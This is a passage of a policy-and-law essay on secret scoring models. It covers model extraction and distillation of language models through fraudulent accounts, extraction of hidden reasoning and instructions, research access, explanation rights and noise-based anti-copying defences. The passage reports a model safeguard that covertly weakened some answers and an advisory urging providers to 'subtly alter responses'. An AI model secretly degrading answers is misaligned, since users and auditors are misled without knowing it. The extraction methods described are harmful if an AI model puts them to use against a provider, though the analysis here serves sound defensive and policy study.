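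These rules are a rather poor fit for a service that people can only query. The shop's engineer who solved for the weights of a fraud score never possessed the model. She could argue that the company had made it available to the public, but that is hard to argue if every customer has to sign a contract. In the United States, the contract's effect is uncertain too, because a promise not to analyse something isn't clearly a duty to keep it secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California ruled that breaking a licence's ban on reverse engineering did not by itself make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

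The decided case closest to model extraction concerned life-insurance quotes. Compulife had a database of insurers' rates and gave free quotes on a public website. People working for a competitor used a program to request quotes for every combination of personal details in two postal areas, and collected about 43 million quotes. In 2020 an American federal appeals court ruled that anyone could lawfully look up a quote, but that taking so many could be misappropriation of the database behind them. The court upheld a judgment for Compulife in 2024.

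A company whose model has been copied would rely on the Compulife case, because it suggests that mass querying can be improper even if each query is allowed. But Compulife's competitor took the data itself, whereas training a surrogate model on a service's answers is closer to the reverse engineering that the statute permits. The ruling also binds federal courts in only three states.

No appeals court appears to have decided whether copying a model through its answers is theft of a trade secret. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical on claims including breach of contract, trade-secret theft and computer misuse. It alleged that someone at Pathway had used another person's medical identification number to get access, then tricked the service into revealing its hidden instructions. Copyright is unlikely to protect a model's answers,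 because a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that a work needs a human author, which those answers generally lack.

### When querying is unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer misuse, covers anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access (18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)). For years, prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms violated the Act.

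The Supreme Court rejected much of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the test under the Act is whether a person may enter that part of the computer, whatever their purpose. By the same reasoning, an engineer who uses a valid account to collect scores she is entitled to obtain doesn't commit a crime under the Act, even if she is forbidden to use them to build a copy. But the Court left open whether a contract can limit access, or only technical barriers can.

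In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., considered whether researchers risked prosecution for breaking websites' terms of use. Two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' ranking algorithms discriminated, but the sites' terms forbade false information. Judge John Bates ruled that breaking public websites' terms in this way wouldn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. His ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) strengthened his reading of the Act.

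Companies have a stronger claim against people who get around a technical block. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A company that sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must usually also show at least $5,000 in losses. In January 2025 a judge overturned a jury's verdict for Ryanair against Booking.com because the airline hadn't shown that much.

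A company can lose a computer misuse claim and still win a claim for breach of contract. In 2022 an appeals court ruled that hiQ, a data company, probably hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly because its contractors used fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

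EU law draws a similar line. Article 3 of Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access to a computer system when someone gains it by breaching a security measure. According to the directive's introduction, breaking terms of service shouldn't lead to criminal liability if that is the only reason the access was unauthorised.

### A hard test: copying language models

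These bans are hard to enforce against distillation of language models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. Both companies can afford to look for violations. But most of the companies they accuse are in China, where an American judgment would be difficult to enforce and where Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude.

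In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions by generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

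The accounts came through businesses that resell access to American models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests to hide it. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. If Anthropic closes an account only after that many exchanges, the copier keeps the answers and loses only the price of another account.

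The responses Anthropic listed in February included better detection, stricter checks on new accounts and sharing information with other companies, but not a lawsuit. To win a lawsuit, Anthropic would have to prove that a particular developer controlled accounts opened in other people's names, and it would probably have to explain in court how it had found those accounts.

Public accusation and account closures don't seem to have reduced the copying. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic named seven Chinese developers, including the original three. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for five of them. The periods differ in length, so the last column shows the average number of exchanges per day.

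| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in its whole February report. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and Anthropic may have chosen unusually busy weeks. But nothing in these figures suggests that the bans deterred anyone.

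OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes a separate campaign to obtain the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. It attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but couldn't say whether everyone involved belonged to one operation.

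OpenAI also said that the operators hadn't broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to users' stored conversations. That may make a computer-misuse claim harder, since the operators got what they wanted by sending requests to a service that accepted them. But unlike an engineer collecting scores she has paid for, they obtained reasoning that OpenAI deliberately hides from users. OpenAI could therefore argue that nobody was entitled to obtain it, which is the test in *Van Buren*. Using stolen payment cards is illegal regardless of the terms of use, and Anthropic says that some of the networks copying Claude use them, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

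Some developers copy a model without using the provider's service themselves. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers buy logs of conversations that other people, using legitimate accounts, had with American models. Even if the seller broke a contract with the provider, the buyer never agreed to one. Closing accounts doesn't work well either, because until someone sells the logs, the accounts look like ordinary customers' accounts and may be just that.

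### Accusations, denials and the strength of the evidence

The American government supports the companies' claims. According to ASIS International, the White House alleged in an April memo that there had been industrial-scale copying through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies alleged that the six companies had broken American providers' terms of use, and thought the Chinese government probably knew.

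At least one claim in the advisory conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. Either the agencies have the dates wrong or they mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. This is a reason not to treat the lists of copied models as exact, though it doesn't disprove the main allegation.

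China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese developers. Moonshot denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported that Alibaba had not replied to their inquiry about an earlier accusation. Tian Feng, the Chinese expert they interviewed, called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

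The accusers supplied all the figures for exchanges and accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they name, and Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that Anthropic used its February findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the July campaign to Moonshot. Publishing such evidence would help the next copier avoid detection, but without it outsiders can't check the companies' conclusions. The counts also don't show how much of the material went into training, or how much it improved the resulting models.

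Reuters found some independent evidence in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 in a similar way in 2025. These documents show that Chinese developers train on American models' answers and that some openly publish their methods. They provide little evidence about secret campaigns involving millions of exchanges.

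Reuters also says that distillation is not illegal, and the American government has had trouble finding a law to use against it. In July, American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no firm commitment. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed nobody over distillation by mid-October.

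Technical measures have had more visible results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) said early evidence suggested that new defences left copiers with 90% to 99% less data. The company had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in less than two hours. OpenAI's later post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, reported that simulated attempts to extract private reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against a newer model with updated ones. Both companies were testing their own defences. Anthropic said it expected the contest to continue and hadn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new measures.

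In November the United States restricted access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. This limits how much computing power Chinese developers can rent, whether or not they copy anyone's model. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites reports that Zhipu's next model was behind schedule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told Lin that measures against distillation would probably affect updates to existing models sooner, while the chip rules would have a major effect on training new ones. If Chinese models now improve more slowly, it will be difficult to tell how much of the slowdown comes from the chip rules and how much from the measures against distillation.

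A company that sells credit or fraud scores can enforce its ban more easily than Anthropic can, because most of its customers are identifiable businesses with assets in countries whose courts it can use.

### Researchers caught by the same clauses

An auditor's queries can look much like those of someone trying to copy the model. Anthropic describes the signs of distillation as huge volume in a few areas and highly repetitive requests. An auditor testing whether a model judges job applicants differently by race might send it 10,000 CVs that are identical except for the name, and those queries would show the same signs.

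Researchers have already lost access over terms of use. AlgorithmWatch, one of the groups behind OpenSCHUFA, had volunteers install a browser add-on to study how Instagram ranked posts. It ended the project in 2021 after Facebook complained that the study broke its terms. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action, though Facebook denied planning to sue. X did sue the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts from the site for critical reports. A federal judge found that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published and dismissed the case in March 2024, after the group had paid lawyers to defend it.

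*Sandvig* gives researchers some protection from prosecution but doesn't stop a company from closing their accounts. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research or people who have only broken a website's terms. It defines security research as testing for security flaws, so a study of racial bias may not qualify. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on bias in generative AI from the law against bypassing digital locks. Its main reason was that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from that law.

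*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also promise not to close those researchers' accounts, or at least to give them a fair way to appeal. The paper argued that strict terms discourage honest researchers, who fear losing access, more than they discourage people who intend harm. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer.

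Companies have reason to be cautious about promising not to close researchers' accounts, because the promise would make it more valuable to pose as a researcher. Anthropic said in February that copiers most commonly set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could leave the vetting to universities or other independent bodies, so that a company couldn't choose only friendly researchers. This would help if the vetting were good, but it would slow down researchers outside well-known institutions.

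Another reason for caution is that testing a safeguard can reveal how to defeat it. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for a safeguard in its Fable 5 model that, without telling users, weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced language models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) described a huge outcry. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, but said it had made the wrong choice and would show users when the safeguard applied.

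Hidden changes to a model's answers harm an audit more than a closed account does, because an auditor whose account is closed knows that the study is over. The three American agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. If a company mistook an auditor for someone copying its model, she would collect altered answers and publish false findings about it, without any sign that something was wrong.

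Some researchers in the European Union don't have to rely on a company's promise, because Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give eligible researchers access to public data for studying certain risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. The Act doesn't give them the same right to test a credit bureau's score or a fraud model like Sift's.

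## What does secrecy cost the people who are scored?

The management researcher Hatim Rahman studied one of the world's largest online marketplaces for freelance work, which had replaced a rating that workers understood with one they couldn't figure out. His 2021 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly* grew out of his doctoral thesis. *Invisible cages* (Rahman, 2019) draws on interviews with freelancers and clients, a large archive of documents, including company announcements and users' forum discussions, and his own experience of using the marketplace. Nobody assigned freelancers to the old or new rating at random, so the study is better evidence of how people reacted than of how much the change harmed them.

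Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* reports that under the old system, clients scored each finished project, and more valuable projects counted for more. Almost everyone had close to five stars, so the rating was little help in choosing between freelancers. Rahman's own summary, *Opaque Algorithms Are Creating an Invisible Cage for Platform Workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021), says the old rating was easy to game. Gaming may not fully explain the high ratings, since many clients probably dislike giving a bad mark to someone they have worked with.

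The marketplace then introduced a secret formula, and far fewer freelancers got top scores. Some saw their score fall after a project in which nothing seemed to have gone wrong. They could not appeal or find out more. Rahman was surprised that the most experienced and successful freelancers understood the new score no better than anyone else. When people thought they had worked out the formula, it changed or someone else reported the opposite experience.

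Freelancers' reactions depended on how much they needed the marketplace and whether their score had fallen. Gaskell reports that highly rated freelancers who relied on it for income tended to experiment after their score fell, while those whose scores had held up did less on the site to protect them. Some freelancers asked clients to deal with them privately, which could get their accounts suspended and earned the marketplace nothing. Others looked for work elsewhere but found no site with as many clients.

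Rahman calls the experiments "superstitious reactivity", because nobody could check whether they worked. For example, suppose a freelancer's score changes every two weeks, chance events typically move it by 4 points, and she suspects that declining invitations lowers it by 2 points. To estimate the effect with a typical error of 1 point, she would have to accept every invitation for 32 updates and decline every one for another 32. That would take about two and a half years, and the formula would have to stay the same throughout.

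The new formula gave freelancers different scores, but random numbers would have done that too, so the differences don't prove that it identified the good freelancers. Keeping the formula secret made gaming harder, but it also left freelancers who wanted to do better work with no idea what to improve. If a freelancer's score fell because clients found her slow to reply, telling her so could have helped her, her clients and the marketplace.

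In *Episode 511* of the unSILOed Podcast, Rahman offered the plausible guess that platforms prefer secrecy partly because it limits their exposure to lawsuits as well as to gaming.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

In Houston, Texas, a secret score put teachers' jobs at risk. From 2011 the school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and used the resulting score to sort teachers into five groups. Teachers below −2 went into the lowest group, so a teacher at −2.01 was rated lower than one at −1.99, although an expert for the teachers said the difference meant nothing.

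The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in 2012 it made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract. The teachers' union and several teachers sued. According to the ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), SAS withheld the program's code from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not verify the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had.

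A mistake could also be hard to correct once someone found it. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score without paying to run the whole analysis again, and that doing so might change everyone else's scores. The judge, Stephen Smith, was more troubled that a teacher would need the data behind every score to be sure her own was right, because each score depended on all the others.

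The US Constitution requires a public employer to give teachers facing dismissal enough detail about the reasons to show any error in them. Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had overturned their dismissals. Smith found that the Houston teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check their scores, and allowed their claim to go ahead. But he didn't think SAS should have to reveal its program. If secret scores prevent a fair hearing, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

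The district settled before trial. It agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers couldn't independently test or challenge the scores, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

The ruling protected teachers against miscalculated scores but not against a poor formula. Smith rejected the claim that EVAAS was too unreliable to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". He also rejected the claim that EVAAS was too vague to show teachers how to get better ratings. He thought it was enough that teachers knew roughly what it measured and knew they could lose their jobs over low scores.

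### A secret score in a criminal court

Eric Loomis had more at stake than the Houston teachers, but his challenge failed. Police in Wisconsin had found him driving a car used in a shooting, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer. His pre-sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, partly from answers to a questionnaire. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison.

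Eric Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of COMPAS because its maker, Northpointe, kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* explains that his sentence was lawful because the judge had also relied on other, independent factors. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), judges could keep using COMPAS if they observed certain "limitations and cautions". It also notes that the developer of COMPAS said he hadn't designed it for sentencing.

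The Wisconsin Supreme Court required reports containing COMPAS results to warn that some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately rates minorities as high-risk, and that nobody had yet tested it in Wisconsin, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). These warnings are honest but hard to use, because a judge who reads them still doesn't know whether the score in front of her is too high, or by how much.

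People can sometimes test a scoring algorithm for bias without knowing its formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was later charged with new crimes. Among those not charged, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups have different rates of recorded reoffending. But Loomis couldn't use this data to find out how COMPAS had arrived at his own score.

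The two courts differed mainly over how much the score had influenced the decision. Houston also argued that its score was only one factor, but its policy aimed to remove low-scoring teachers. Wisconsin's court accepted that COMPAS hadn't determined Loomis's sentence. This distinction is reasonable up to a point, but a score can do harm without deciding a case alone. If a mistaken rating turned a five-year sentence into a six-year one, the defendant would lose a year because of an error he couldn't find.

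Both cases concerned public bodies, which the Constitution requires to treat people fairly. Private lenders and freelance marketplaces don't have the same constitutional duty, so people scored by companies depend on other laws.

### Credit scores under European law

When one company calculates a score and another uses it, neither may take responsibility for the result. A bank that refuses a loan may not know how the credit bureau calculated the score, while the bureau can say that the bank made the decision. The same happens in recruitment. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* points out that employers often have little idea how their software ranks applicants, so even a sympathetic recruiter may be unable to explain a rejection.

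The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap for credit scores in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it worked, but withheld the features and their weights, calling them trade secrets. In case C-634/21, the Court ruled that calculating a score automatically is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau must therefore comply with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, and which requires safeguards.

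In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), case C-203/22, the Court explained what a company has to disclose. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed that she had very good credit. It told her it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed trade secrecy for the rest.

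An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the decision, thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the new court said CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give her a list of scores produced by the same formula in the six months before and after hers, which would have been a very good training set for a surrogate model.

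The Court of Justice gave CK a right to an explanation but didn't endorse the expert's list. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. It can't just hand over a complicated formula or refuse to explain because its model is too complex. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment of CK differed from the result it had sent her.

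A company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much of it the scored person may see. The EU's Court of Justice rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access if disclosure would endanger a trade secret, because EU law requires the company's interests to be weighed against the person's in each case.

This arrangement lets someone check a secret formula without publishing it, but CK would have to trust an official to notice an error that she might have spotted herself. The process is also slow. The ruling from Luxembourg came more than five years after the 2019 decision in her favour, when the €10-a-month contract probably mattered little to her, and the Austrian court still had to apply it.

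### Rules for explaining search and marketplace rankings

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019/1150) entitles sellers to a more general explanation. Article 5 requires online marketplaces to state in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking, and why those matter more than others. Search engines must publish a similar description for the websites they rank. Neither has to reveal its algorithm, or any information that would, "with reasonable certainty", enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

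The wording rules out the assumption that every disclosure leads to harmful gaming. A marketplace can't use the exemption to hide the fact that delivery times affect rank, because a seller who delivers faster isn't deceiving anyone. It has a better case for hiding the exact purchase patterns it uses to flag suspected fake orders. But a seller can't learn from a description of the main parameters why her own product fell from third place to thirtieth.

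Article 5 helps only businesses that sell to consumers, so it doesn't help freelancers who work for other companies. Directive 2024/2831, on platform work, should help some of them. It requires companies to tell people who work through their platforms which main parameters automated systems use to make decisions about them, and the relative importance of those parameters. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

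The EU may repeal Regulation 2019/1150 as part of its plan to simplify its digital laws, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* follows through the legislative process. In June 2026 the Council of the European Union's compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the repeal, but the text was still under negotiation, so the regulation was still in force. A separate law with a similar name, which eases the rules on AI, made faster progress, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

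The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, takes some of its definitions from the 2019 regulation, including the definition of a search engine. Göhsl (2026) argues in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that legislators will have to revise that Act before repealing the regulation. If the repeal goes through, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act will still require many online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems.

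### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the decision relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to tell her the score and the main factors that lowered it, generally no more than four.

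A lender has to be able to work out those reasons. The invented lender refused a borrower who had one late payment, a ten-year-old account and 60% of her card limit in use. She lost 120 points for her balance and 40 for the late payment, so the lender would list the balance as the first reason. In a neural network, the effect of a high balance may depend on everything else in her file, and different methods of attributing the refusal to each factor can produce different reasons.

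The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if they use complex algorithms, and that not understanding their own model is no excuse. They also can't choose the nearest item on a standard form if it doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular spending habits, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

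The CFPB has since relied less on guidance and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the circulars interpreted duties that already existed in the Act and Regulation B, so lenders must give specific reasons whatever happens to the guidance. Regulation B's official commentary also says that a lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant, though.

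These duties cover credit, so they don't help a customer when a shop's fraud filter blocks her purchase, or a freelancer when his rating falls. They also don't require lenders to give applicants the formula. A refused borrower can dispute a late payment that was recorded by mistake, but she can't check whether the lender added up her points correctly.

### How much an explanation helps a manipulator

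The hypothetical lender could explain its decision to the refused borrower while revealing much less than its formula. Companies that object to giving explanations often argue as if any explanation meant publishing the formula.

| What the lender discloses | What an honest borrower can do | What a manipulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Your card balance is too high" | Check the balance and reduce it | One feature to change, but not by how much |
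| A list of the main factors | Plan how to improve, and question irrelevant factors | Which features to try, including any surprising ones |
| The formula and threshold | Check the calculation and test it on other people | The cheapest change that will pass |

The reason in the first row helps an honest borrower far more than a manipulator, who could have guessed that a high card balance counts against a borrower. American lenders have given such reasons for about 50 years and still find credit scores worth buying. Their experience doesn't show how much gaming the reasons caused, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that giving reasons makes scores useless.

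A more precise reason can reveal much more. Suppose the lender tells the borrower it would have approved her if she had used no more than 25% of her limit. That is better advice, but it also shows a dishonest borrower exactly how much to hide on the reporting date. If two other borrowers share similar explanations with her, they can work out the whole rule.

| Late payments | Account age | Highest card use the lender would accept |
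|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 25% |
| 0 | 10 years | 45% |
| 1 | 20 years | 40% |

The first two rows show that a late payment lowers the limit on card use by 20 percentage points. The first and third show that ten more years of account history raise it by 15 points, or 1.5 points a year. The limit is therefore 30 − 20 × (late payments) + 1.5 × (account age), and this formula predicts every decision the lender will make.

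This is a small-scale version of the extraction through explanations described earlier, and the Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case encourages explanations of this type. Copying a real model with dozens of features would take many more explanations. A lender could make copying harder by rounding the target to "below 20%", which is safe for this borrower but hides the exact boundary. But the lender would then be advising her to pay off $250 more than necessary on a $5,000 limit.

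A list of main factors helps a manipulator more when the factors aren't obvious. The companies that rented out credit histories knew without a list that old accounts help. In the Kenyan experiment, few people would have guessed that sending fewer texts made them look richer, so a list that mentioned texts would have helped them game the formula. But a borrower refused a loan because of her texting habits also has the most reason to ask what texting has to do with repaying a loan.

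The case for withholding even a single reason is stronger for fraud filters. If a shop tells a thief that it blocked his order because another shop reported the card, he'll discard the card and try another. But an honest cardholder blocked by mistake needs the same information to correct the record. The shop could ask her to prove her identity before telling her more, which would take her a few minutes and be much harder for the thief.

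Disclosing the formula would help manipulators more than any other disclosure, and most borrowers would get little from seeing it. They would benefit mainly because somebody competent could check it for mistakes and bias. SCHUFA's newer score shows people the points they get for each criterion, but a company unwilling to disclose that much can still let an auditor or a court examine the formula in private. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to limit who sees the formula, but it doesn't justify refusing to tell a borrower why she was turned down.

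## What protects a score when its method is known?

A lender reveals part of its formula each time it explains a refusal, so it needs protection that still works when people know roughly how it scores them. Copying the formula and gaming the score call for different measures. A fraud-scoring company can slow copying by limiting how many scores a shop can request, but this kind of limit doesn't stop a borrower from hiding her debts on the reporting date. If a lender gets her balance from her bank, she can't lie about it, but the lender's formula is no harder for a rival to copy.

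Once a company publishes its model's weights, no one needs to work them out by copying the model. Measures against copying therefore matter to a company that has disclosed its features and type of model but wants to keep the weights secret.

### Returning less information

The simplest measure against copying is to give less detailed answers. A fraud-scoring company could sort orders into five risk bands instead of returning a probability. A copier would have to search for the boundaries between bands, which takes more queries but still works. The bands are also less useful to honest customers. A jeweller that wants to review every order with more than a 10% chance of fraud can't tell which orders those are if the lowest band runs from 0 to 20%.

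Wang and colleagues' method, Caliber, keeps the detailed scores but adds random noise to them for accounts that the company suspects of copying. Suppose a model rates an order 4.0 for "accept", 2.5 for "review" and 1.0 for "block", and recommends the option with the highest rating. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each rating already makes the copier's training data less exact, but "review" overtakes "accept" less than 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5, "review" overtakes "accept" 24% of the time.

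The same noise would do more damage to a model whose ratings lie closer together. Caliber therefore measures the strength of the noise as

*v* = *σ*² / *S*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *S* is the model's median gap between its first and second choices. The company runs the model on test cases, fits a curve showing how accuracy falls as *v* rises, and reads off the noise that gives the accuracy it wants. Across more than 30 combinations of models and test sets, the result missed the target by roughly 1% on average.

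Wang and colleagues tested the method on a language model that answered 72% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. A simulated copier sent the model 12,042 other questions and used the returned scores to train three smaller models. The last column of the table gives results after noise had reduced the original model's accuracy to 53.1%.

| Size of the copier's model | Accuracy before copying | After copying normal scores | After copying noisy scores |
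|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 59.0% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 67.8% | 62.9% |

The two larger models gained nothing from the noisy scores. In a similar test with image classifiers, noise made the copies 9 to 11 percentage points less accurate.

Someone copying a model can reduce the random noise in its answers by sending the same picture several times and averaging the results. With 16 queries per picture, the copy was as accurate as one trained without noise. The company can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same input, which made the 16 repeats useless. The copier then has to send slightly different versions of each picture, which takes more work but is still possible.

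Wang and colleagues argue that adding noise is gentler than closing an account, so a company can treat more people as suspects. But at the strongest setting they tested for copying, the noise changed about four in ten of the model's answers, and more in close cases. A wrongly suspected shop might prefer a closed account to weeks of inaccurate fraud scores, because it would at least notice the closure.

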